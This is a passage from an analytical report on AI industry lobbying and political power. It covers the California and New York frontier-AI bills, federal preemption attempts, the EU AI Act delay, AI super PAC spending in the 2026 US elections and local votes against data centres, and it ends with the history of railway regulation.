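Most research on campaign donations has trouble separating cause from effect, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. Kalla and Broockman avoided this problem with an experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In the summer of 2013, a liberal group, CREDO Action, asked 191 House offices for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who would attend had donated to a political campaign. The group described them as "local campaign donors" in its emails to a randomly chosen third of the offices, and as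 "local constituents" in its emails to the rest.

Offices that knew about the donations were no more likely to grant a meeting, but they sent more senior people. The member of Congress or the chief of staff attended in 12.5% of these offices (about eight of 64), compared with 2.4% of the others (about three of 127). A gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, but with so few of these meetings, its exact size is uncertain.

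The emails did not say that anyone had donated to the politician they were sent to, so a large donor who hands over a cheque in person probably gets more attention than the experiment found. But the experiment measured only access, and about the same share of offices in each group later signed on to the bill. Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, found no sign of favouritism when donors requested public records from American cities. That was a weaker test of favouritism, because the law requires cities to answer such requests, while members of Congress can meet whomever they like.

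### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", meaning that business has less influence over policy when voters care more about the issue. The line comes from *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, the last chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). For the book, he studied rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, and the much more public arguments over executive pay. Few voters care about takeover rules, and managers mostly got the ones they wanted. He attributes this to managers' skill at lobbying and legislators' deference, rather than to campaign donations.

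When voters ignore an issue, a minister has little to gain from learning the details and can leave them to experts, many of whom work for the industry. Journalists rely on the same experts. A scandal changes these incentives. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, politicians wanted credit for dealing with conflicts of interest at accounting firms, and business reporters had a reason to study how audits work. *Quiet politics* (2011), a commentary on the book, uses Enron to show how quickly the public can become interested in a boring subject.

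A study by Mark Smith, as described in American Affairs, supports a similar conclusion. It covered more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the biggest spenders on lobbying, took a position. The Chamber tended to lose unless the public agreed with it, because the issues that unite all of business are often ones that voters notice. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between attention and policy change, but this doesn't contradict Culpepper, whose theory concerns who wins rather than how often policy changes.

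Culpepper revised the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021). He notes that business associations have weakened and that individual companies, especially the technology giants, now lobby for themselves. Governments can therefore play them off against each other, as Britain did with its large banks after the financial crisis. He also warns that public attention restrains business only if people get roughly the same news. A collection of articles on his work, summarised by FAOS (2021), a Danish research centre, adds that an issue's salience can change and that companies work to keep issues quiet.

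Calling an issue salient just because business lost makes the theory impossible to refute. The evidence of attention has to come from another source, such as news coverage or polls.

Voters can worry about AI in general and still pay little attention to AI law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith observe that AI was rarely the headline issue even in the 2026 midterm campaign. If Culpepper is right, AI companies should lose on simple questions that people recognise, such as fake nude images, and win on technical ones, such as how large a model must be before a law covers it. When one bill contains both kinds of question, companies may fail to stop the bill but get their way on most of the details. Baumgartner's results suggest instead that whoever wants a new law will usually fail, whether or not voters are watching.

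### California's two bills

California's SB 1047 would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, build in a way to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors every year. The state could have sued developers whose models caused a disaster. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Its supporters included Elon Musk, the actors' union and two of the most cited researchers in AI, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The legislature passed it by large majorities, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

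The bill's opponents got exactly what they wanted despite heavy press coverage. This is a problem for Culpepper's theory, unless most of the readers already worked on AI. The polls suggest that they may have. Supporters and the state's chamber of commerce published surveys with opposite results, which often happens when people have no firm view and answer according to how the question describes the bill.

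Newsom justified his veto on policy grounds, arguing that a law based on a model's size would miss small models used in dangerous ways and give the public a false sense of security. This objection is reasonable, although a law on large models need not prevent another on small ones. He also noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, which suggests that structural power played some part. In the previous month, Newsom had signed more than a dozen other AI bills, including protections for actors against digital copies of themselves. Those bills had well-organised supporters and placed little burden on frontier developers.

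Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish and follow safety policies, to report serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and not to punish employees who warn about catastrophic risks. It has no compulsory audits and no shutdown requirement. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and since the main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a single fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

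Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, while trade groups representing other large companies opposed it and failed to stop it. But most of the leading developers had already promised to publish safety policies, so the law made those promises binding and added little to their costs. The companies' influence may explain why SB 53 differed from the bill Newsom had vetoed. Another possible explanation is that after the veto he asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. A careful government might have started with these measures even without lobbying, because it needs information before it can set good standards.

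### New York's RAISE Act

New York is a cleaner test because the legislature had already agreed on a text. Both chambers passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act by large majorities in June 2025. But a New York governor can agree to sign a bill in exchange for the legislature's promise to amend it later. Governor Kathy Hochul did this, signing the bill in December after private negotiations.

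| | Bill passed in June 2025 | Terms agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing power for training | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
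| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| New oversight office | None | One in the Department of Financial Services |

Technology companies and investors wanted Hochul to veto the bill or bring it closer to California's law, and they largely got the second. The most important clause was the ban on releasing an unreasonably dangerous model, because no other clause could have stopped a release. It was removed in private negotiations, as Culpepper would expect. The sponsors, Alex Bores and Andrew Gounardes, kept the 72-hour deadline, which is much stricter than California's, and gained an office that may become a capable regulator.

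Hochul had other reasons to compromise. Companies find it easier to follow two similar laws than two different ones, and a large gap between the states would have strengthened the case for a federal override. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws about a week earlier. An industry super PAC had also announced plans to spend heavily against Bores, who was running for Congress, but nobody has shown that this affected Hochul.

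### The ten-year moratorium

The 2025 attempt to block state AI laws is a clear example of quiet politics. On 22 May the House passed the president's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill ran to hundreds of pages, and one clause would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI, Meta, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had all argued for a single national approach, and technology trade groups lobbied for the moratorium. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the clause was there and would have voted against the bill if she had.

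The clause then became well known. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to it, as did child-safety groups and musicians who feared that AI would copy their voices. The industry was divided, with Amodei opposing the clause in the *New York Times*. In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband and then agreed with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee to shorten it to five years, with exceptions for laws that protect children and artists. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

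The companies lost completely, but the margin makes them look weaker than they were. The result had still looked uncertain a day or two before the vote. Once the deal collapsed, senators had no reason to support a clause that was going to fail, and Cruz himself voted to remove it.

Public attention helps explain the defeat, but many of the clause's opponents were state officials defending their own powers, who would have had reason to fight it even if no voter had heard of it. The clause's supporters also needed to pass a new law. Removing the clause took a simple majority of senators, while a separate bill to restore it would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Culpepper and Baumgartner would both have predicted this result, so it doesn't show which of them is right.

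### Later attempts to override state laws

Supporters of a federal override tried again within months. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported in November that Republicans were circulating language for an override. House leaders hoped to put it in the annual defence bill, another long measure that Congress almost always passes, but gave up in early December after objections from both parties.

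Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some of their federal broadband money. The order gave the industry federal help against state laws, but a president can't repeal those laws, so companies must still obey each one unless a court or Congress overrides it. The order also asked Congress to pass an override but exempted child-safety laws from it, which suggests that the White House had learned in July where the opposition was strongest.

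In June 2026 the Obernolte–Trahan draft offered much more in return for its three-year freeze on state laws about AI development. The 269-page draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) adds that it would also have extended a 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks. Labour unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, although a Democrat had co-written it.

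By late September, the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026). As of early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI laws. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms, though they think a federal standard is now possible.

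In May 2025, supporters of a federal override of state AI laws asked for ten years and offered almost nothing in return. By the end of June they would accept five years with exceptions, and a year later the main House proposal was three years with compulsory audits. The companies and their allies have therefore lost bargaining power, at least in Congress, though much of this is because blocking a bill is easier than passing one. The same obstacles have stopped strict federal AI legislation just as reliably.

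### Europe: lobbying on the AI Act

The European Union is a useful comparison because its AI Act became law in 2024, before any American state had comprehensive rules for frontier models. The European Commission's 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI. It banned a few, such as social scoring by governments, and imposed duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that sorts job applications. The companies that make general-purpose models wanted those duties to fall on whoever put a model to a risky use. In a paper it sent to EU officials in 2022, which *Time* later published, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system.

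After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament amended the draft AI Act to place duties on the makers of such models. In November 2023 the governments of France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct written by the companies. The French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against binding rules.

The final Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to provide some documentation, with exemptions for many open models. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them against theft and report incidents. OpenAI succeeded in keeping general-purpose models from being classed automatically as high-risk, but the industry still faced binding duties. ChatGPT's fame probably helped bring about those duties, which supports the salience theory. Lobbying may not explain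 the position of France and Germany, because both governments wanted European rivals to the American companies and might have protected their start-ups without being asked.

### Europe: the delay and the new ban

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip-machine maker ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of these rules and those on general-purpose models. The Commission proposed a delay that November as part of its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to digital laws. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the original deadline. It postponed the duties by 16 months, to December 2027, for most high-risk systems, and by 12 months, to August 2028, for AI built into products such as medical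 devices and lifts. The rules on general-purpose models, which had begun to apply in August 2025, were not paused.

The companies therefore got most of what they wanted on the high-risk rules. The advantage of the status quo should have made this difficult, because delaying the rules required a new law approved by both the Parliament and the member governments. Few voters follow the AI Act's timetable, so the result fits Culpepper's theory better than Baumgartner's.

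But there were reasons for a delay besides lobbying. European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that specify how to comply, and several countries had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a company trying to obey the law could spend a great deal and still not know whether it had succeeded. The US government had also been pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. Some delay was probably sensible, though a government that cared more about the deadline might have given the standards bodies more staff several years earlier.

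The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. European lawmakers added the ban in response to an outrage in many countries around the start of 2026, when users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, produce sexualised pictures of real women and children. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

Within one law, the companies won on a technical timetable and lost on a subject that anyone could understand. The same legislators voted on both in the same months, so differences between countries or governments can't explain the contrast, but the cost of the rules might. Hardly any respectable company earns much from fake nude images, while thousands of companies would have had to comply with the high-risk rules. A better test of the effect of public attention would be a popular rule that threatened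 a large part of the industry's income, and neither Europe nor the United States has yet passed one for AI.

### Watching the vote, missing the details

The AI cases slightly favour Culpepper's theory. The advantage of the status quo explains why SB 1047 failed and why Congress has not overridden the states, but not why Europe changed its timetable or why the RAISE Act lost its most important clause after both chambers had passed the bill. SB 1047 is the hardest case for Culpepper, because it attracted the most press of the state bills and was also the one on which the companies did best.

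Seven or eight cases can't settle the question, especially since they are the fights that became famous. They would leave out a bill that died in committee after a few phone calls, so they probably make AI companies look weaker than they are.

Even so, the industry's defeats in 2025 count against the broad version of the fourth premise, that ordinary politics is too weak to overcome the firms' resistance. Governors, attorneys general and senators defeated the industry's main request twice that year, using powers they already had. But they were defending the right of states to make rules, and the rules that states then made were mild. Nobody has yet used ordinary politics to give an American government the power to stop the release of a dangerous model, although New York came close.

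Public attention is also hard to sustain. Opponents of the moratorium had to hold it for only about six weeks before a vote ended the moratorium. But European standards bodies have been working on the technical rules for high-risk AI since 2021, and companies pay some of the committee members who write them.

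## What did the 2026 US elections show about AI money and public opposition?

In 2026, American voters chose among candidates whom AI investors and executives had spent money to help or defeat, first in party primaries and then in the general election on 3 November. Dozens of towns also voted directly on data centres. The industry did badly in both kinds of vote. But the results may not reflect opposition to AI itself, because Democrats did well almost everywhere that year and people may have voted against data centres to avoid higher electricity bills.

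### The two networks

The larger super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million and favors light regulation and a single national standard for AI. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale also donated. The network supports Democrats through the super PAC Think Big and Republicans through another, American Mission.

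Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. It also has one super PAC for each party, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Its link with Anthropic is less direct than many headlines suggest. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to an allied nonprofit, Public First Action, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because Anthropic's money could cover the nonprofit's research and lobbying and free other donors' money for campaigns. The nonprofit doesn't disclose those donors, so outsiders can't tell how much this happened.

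Leading the Future has also been secretive. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) describes an analysis by the news site The Intercept, which found that the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

The networks disagree less about policy than their fights suggest. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. They mainly disagree about whether a federal law should override state AI laws, and on what terms.

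### A method from the crypto industry

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised far more money than it needed for any one race. It gave modest help to many candidates of both parties who were almost certain to win, which earned their goodwill and produced a high success rate. It also spent very large sums against a few critics, so that other politicians would notice. It took credit for the defeat of Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat and prominent critic of crypto in the Senate.

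The advertisements need not mention the industry. Before a Texas primary in March 2026, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober, a Republican. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned technology only as a way to defeat China, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Gober won the nomination, but the advertisement had not told voters which AI laws his backers wanted.

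A group can easily achieve a high success rate by backing favourites, so the rate proves little. In 2026 Fairshake's spokesman said that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the safe races from the close ones. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, just over half. About half of its $154.5 million went to the losing side. Its largest loss was in the race that returned Brown to the Senate, where it spent $64 million to defeat him.

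Fear is the more important part of the method. Legislators who see what happened to a colleague may drop their own bills, so a super PAC can influence policy with money it never spends. In *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (2026), published on the eve of the New York primary, Kelsey Piper argued that the crypto playbook does not work for AI. One reason to agree is that AI is unpopular enough for opponents to damage a candidate by pointing out who paid for the advertisements. That attack could do little damage over crypto money, because most voters had no strong feelings about crypto.

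### The New York primary

Leading the Future's first big target was Alex Bores, the co-author of New York's RAISE Act. He was seeking the Democratic nomination in the state's 12th District, a part of Manhattan where the Democratic nominee almost always wins. Bores, a former computer engineer, had worked for Palantir and said he left because of its work on immigration enforcement.

Published figures for the spending differ because reporters counted at different dates and included different groups. In early June, Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* listed $5.5 million spent for Bores and $4.17 million against him. Later reports agree that Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, but they differ on how much his supporters spent. Sataua reports about $15 million from Public First, while Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, counts $19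 million from all the super PACs that favour AI safety.

Two smaller groups probably account for the gap. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged $3.5 million (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A group called Dream NYC had spent about $580,000 by early June. Adding both to Public First's $15 million gives roughly $19 million. Sledge's figure for the two main networks is lower, at $21.3 million, which would leave Public First with about $13 million, almost $2 million less than in the other count. That difference is harder to explain, since both counts date from well after the vote.

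By any of these counts, AI groups spent much more for Bores than against him. All outside groups together spent over $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the year. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support another candidate, Micah Lasher.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, a few thousand votes ahead of Bores. In his victory speech he told the two AI companies that "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". But he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on new data centres, as Axios noted in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Leading the Future had opposed Bores and may have helped to defeat him, but the winner also supported AI regulation. Public First did not get the champion it wanted in Congress, but it could still expect Lasher to vote for regulation there.

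Nobody can tell from the result whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash had almost won him the seat. But Bores also had $19 million of advertising in his favor, and candidates often rise in the polls as voters learn who they are. Rogelberg notes that Lasher had been expected to win. Calvin's better evidence is that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When Axios asked for comment, Leading the Future co-founder Josh Vlasto said the group would keep supporting candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails".

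The effect on other politicians may matter more than the seat. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs the trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending signals. Leading the Future was warning that anyone who promotes AI regulation without the industry's input will face attacks, and Public First was promising to help them. The threat is probably more believable than the promise, because Public First can't spend $15 million on every state legislator who writes a bill.

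At least one legislator, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia, was not frightened. The White House had pressed him to drop his AI transparency bill. He made an issue of AI super PAC money in his state Senate campaign, won his race in the same week as the New York primary, and promised to continue working on AI. Legislators who were frightened would be less likely to talk to reporters, so a few cases like his can't show that the threat failed.

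### The general election

Leading the Future spent much less after New York. By 26 October it had put only $7.4 million into general election races and still had $34 million. Sledge found that just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The network reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

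AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, most of it in primaries. Campaign Legal Center's figure of $180 million is larger because it counts what companies and donors gave, including gifts to nonprofits, rather than what super PACs spent on candidates for Congress.

The competitive general election race that attracted the most AI money was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, had held her Senate seat only since July, when she replaced her late brother, Lindsey Graham. Super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million to support her, according to Sataua, though other counts are as low as $4.1 million. Graham said in an August debate that "we need to build data centers". Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*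 (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an advertisement in which a group that supports Democrats told voters that data centres were paying for Graham's campaign. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7% in a state that Donald Trump had carried by about 18 points two years earlier.

Andrews made the industry's money one of her main lines of attack. But the money also paid for a lot of advertising, and Graham might have lost by more without it.

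Sataua and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, give results for eleven close races in which AI groups spent money:

| Race | AI spending | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future and a linked group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Democrat |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Democrat |
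| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Democrat |
| Florida 25th District | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican). Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Democrat |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Democrat |
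| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Democrat |
| Montana 1st District | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First: $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Republican |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Democrat |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Democrat |

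Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group outside the two main networks. Guardrails Alliance describes itself as a group of workers and activists who want stronger AI rules.

Party explains these results better than AI does. AI groups supported ten Republicans in the eleven races, and nine of them lost. Every Democrat who benefited from AI money won, whether the money came from Leading the Future, as for Moskowitz, or from Public First, as in Colorado. Public First called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). But of the four Republicans in the table whom Public First tried to help or defeat, three lost, including two it had supported.

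A Democrat's loss in a strong Democratic year is more informative than a Republican's. In These Times' *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms* points to Jimmy Gomez, a pro-technology Democrat in California who lost to a progressive in what the news site Punchbowl called an "AI proxy battle". The article, by two organisers from the activist group Make the Road Action, also says that about half of the incumbents who took money from Palantir lost. That figure is weak evidence unless it is adjusted for party, since Republicans who took no money from Palantir were also losing. Gomez's defeat is better evidence, but Moskowitz won with Leading the Future's help in the same month.

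The elections are good evidence that AI money can't guarantee a seat, but poor evidence that it has no effect, because nobody knows how the same candidates would have done without it. The money in safe seats had a purpose other than winning the race. It may help lobbyists get a meeting with the winner, or make the winner less willing to sponsor a bill the donors oppose, and those effects would appear only after the new Congress meets.

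### What towns decided about data centres

Data centres had become a voting issue before the midterms. In Georgia, worries about electricity bills helped Democrats win two seats on the state's utility commission in 2025. In June 2026, Monterey Park, a Californian city of about 60,000 people, voted on a permanent ban on data centres, and early results suggested it would pass easily (Baustin, 2026, *California city on track to pass ballot measure banning data centers*). By 11 August, voters across the country had decided four local measures on data centres and chosen tighter limits each time (Ballotpedia, 2026).

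In November, voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 measures, with the one exception in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) lists measures in ten states. It reports that 77% of voters opposed data centre development and that more than half of the measures began with citizens' petitions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) gives thirteen states, perhaps because it relies on a list of measures for the whole year.

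Some of the measures banned data centres from a town, and others stopped projects that developers had already planned. Ohio towns voted on zoning limits, challenges to rezoning, and changes to city charters. A charter works like a town's constitution, and an Ohio council can't amend it without another public vote, so later officials would find a charter ban hard to undo. Conserve Ohio, a bipartisan movement, helped ten cities and villages propose charter amendments against very large data centres. All ten passed, several with about 70% of the vote or more.

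These towns were not a random sample, because people are more likely to petition for a vote where a developer has proposed an unpopular data centre. But the towns may not be very unusual, since a national Gallup poll found that about seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres in their own community.

Even forty defeats may not slow the industry much, because the United States has more than 19,000 municipalities and a developer who can't build in one can try another. State action would be a greater obstacle. Mansoor (2026) reports in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* that the new Democratic governors of Georgia, Ohio and Texas promised moratoriums on data centre construction. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, also supports a pause.

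### What the polls asked

Polls found broad hostility to AI in 2026, but the results depend heavily on the question:

| Pollster | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News, March | Whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits | 57% of voters thought they do |
| Gallup | Building data centres in the respondent's own community | About 70% opposed |
| CNN, September | The growth of AI | Over 75% had fears and concerns |
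| Wall Street Journal | Whether data centres were a key issue in choosing whom to support for Congress | 56% of voters named them |
| Blue Rose Research | The importance of 39 different issues | AI came 29th |

The NBC and Blue Rose figures come from Rogelberg, the Gallup and CNN figures from Rouhandeh, and the Wall Street Journal figure from In These Times.

The last two results seem to contradict each other, probably in part because voters can call any number of issues important when asked about each one separately. Ranking 39 issues forces them to compare AI with food or health care costs, which matter to them every week. Blue Rose also asked about AI, while the Wall Street Journal asked about data centres and polled later in the year. Blue Rose found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue, so AI may have ranked higher by November.

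NBC asked people to weigh AI's risks against its benefits, so its question is more informative than CNN's question about concerns. Someone can have concerns about AI and still want more of it, and "concerns" can mean anything from annoyance at a chatbot to fear of extinction. People who told Gallup they oppose a local data centre may not oppose AI, just as many people who value electricity would oppose a power station next to their house.

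An earlier poll, from September 2025, found that 44% of Americans would welcome a data centre nearby, according to Fortune (2025). The two polls can't show how much opinion changed within a year, despite the apparent sharp fall in support, because they used different questions and some of the other 56% in the earlier poll may have been undecided.

None of these results shows how many voters want limits on the most capable models. Organisers who talked to voters heard mainly about other issues. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up almost every time he knocked on a door. The organisers from Make the Road Action heard about electricity bills, lost jobs and the use of surveillance technology in immigration enforcement.

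Some opponents of data centres do have broader reasons. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that blocking a building gives people a tangible way to resist the power of technology companies. Americans can vote on the building where a company trains its models, though most will never vote on how it tests them. It would be useful to ask opponents whether they would still object to a data centre if the company paid all its electricity costs, because the industry could easily satisfy those who said no.

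### The coalition

Opposition to the AI industry unites people who rarely cooperate. Bernie Sanders and some Republicans want to slow the construction of data centres, and Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has criticised the centres' effect on electricity prices. In October 2025 both Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe.

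Religious leaders have their own reasons. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because an earlier Pope Leo had defended workers during the industrial revolution, to which he compared AI. Unions fear for their members' jobs and want a say in how employers use AI. In Memphis, Black-led environmental groups have fought the pollution from Elon Musk's xAI data centre. Many small-town residents who oppose data centres don't belong to any national movement.

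QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* campaign has brought together more than 50 organisations, including the climate group Sunrise, the progressive network Indivisible and the campaign finance group End Citizens United, to ask politicians to refuse money from Leading the Future. The pressure is awkward for some candidates. Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon whom Leading the Future had endorsed, distanced herself from the network and then quickly reversed her position, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*.

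The members agree much more about what to stop than about what to do instead. Organisers from Make the Road Action want a jobs guarantee and a tax on AI companies, which few Republicans would support. They also oppose the immigration enforcement that many right-wing populists want to expand. Unions disagree too, because construction unions often support data centres for the work they provide.

The campaign for AI safety also conflicts with the campaign against data centres. Public First supports stricter rules for AI models, but Anthropic, the best-known company behind its cause, needs data centres to train its models. Public First also tried to elect Republicans in Alabama, Florida and Nebraska, while progressive groups such as Indivisible generally work to defeat Republicans. A safety campaigner could argue that a ban on American data centres would move them to countries where American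 law can't reach them. A politician can support both causes, as Lasher does, but a law that satisfied both groups would be harder to write.

Many of the same people opposed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. These disagreements mattered little then because they only had to reject a proposal, whereas passing a law requires them to agree on its text.

### Can the opposition last and become law?

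Electricity bills arrive every month, which may keep people angry for longer than a scandal would. But politicians can respond to complaints about bills without regulating AI models. Jon Husted, the Republican senator whom Brown defeated in Ohio, had once welcomed data centres to the state. As opinion changed, he sponsored legislation to stop households and small businesses from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. If companies agreed to pay those costs, many voters might lose interest, and frontier developers would face no new limits on what they train.

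Maine shows that opposition to data centres is hard to turn into law even when most legislators share it. Its legislature passed a pause on data centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. A second attempt is more likely to succeed after the election of Pingree, who supports a pause. Her support is evidence that voters' views can become law, but only if she maintains it once construction companies and unions ask her for exceptions.

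A moratorium would also give opponents the status quo advantage that Baumgartner and colleagues found. Once a state had paused construction, companies would need the legislature to lift the pause, and opponents could demand stricter rules in return. This advantage would disappear when the pause expired.

Opponents of data centres in Georgia may not need a new law. Democrats won a third seat on the state's five-member utility commission in November, giving them control of it for the first time since 1996. The commission decides how power companies recover their costs, so it can make data centres pay more and households less, but it has no power over the AI models that run in them.

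Rules for those models still depend mostly on Congress and on legislatures such as New York's. Lasher will arrive in Washington with a record on AI safety, and he owes little to either network. Most new Democrats made promises about prices, health care and data centres, and voters who rank AI 29th are unlikely to punish them for neglecting it. Public attention may protect a popular law from industry lobbying, but legislators have to write it first, and the industry can still offer to help them draft it.

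Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the elections, and its donors can easily afford to give more. They may decide that public campaigning has become counterproductive and rely instead on private lobbying, which attracts less attention. In that case, a fall in AI election spending before 2028 would not mean that the industry had given up its influence.

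## Have democracies brought powerful industries under control before?

American governments have overcome the resistance of several powerful industries, but seldom quickly. Railways, oil, medicines and tobacco all eventually came under federal control, with mixed results, but the big online platforms mostly have not.

### Railways

After the Civil War, American railway companies set their own prices. Several lines competed on long routes between large cities, but many towns had only one line, which could charge what it liked. The companies also gave rebates to large customers, and the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)* notes that farmers shipped too little to get them.

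Farmers were the first to organise against the railways. In the 1870s their Granger movement won control of state legislatures in the West and South, and several states set maximum railway rates. The Supreme Court upheld these limits in 1877 but ruled in 1886 that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Congress passed the Interstate Commerce Act in January 1887, after more than 150 bills in nearly twenty years (Gordon, 1986, *Interstate Commerce Act 24 Stat. 379 (1887)*).

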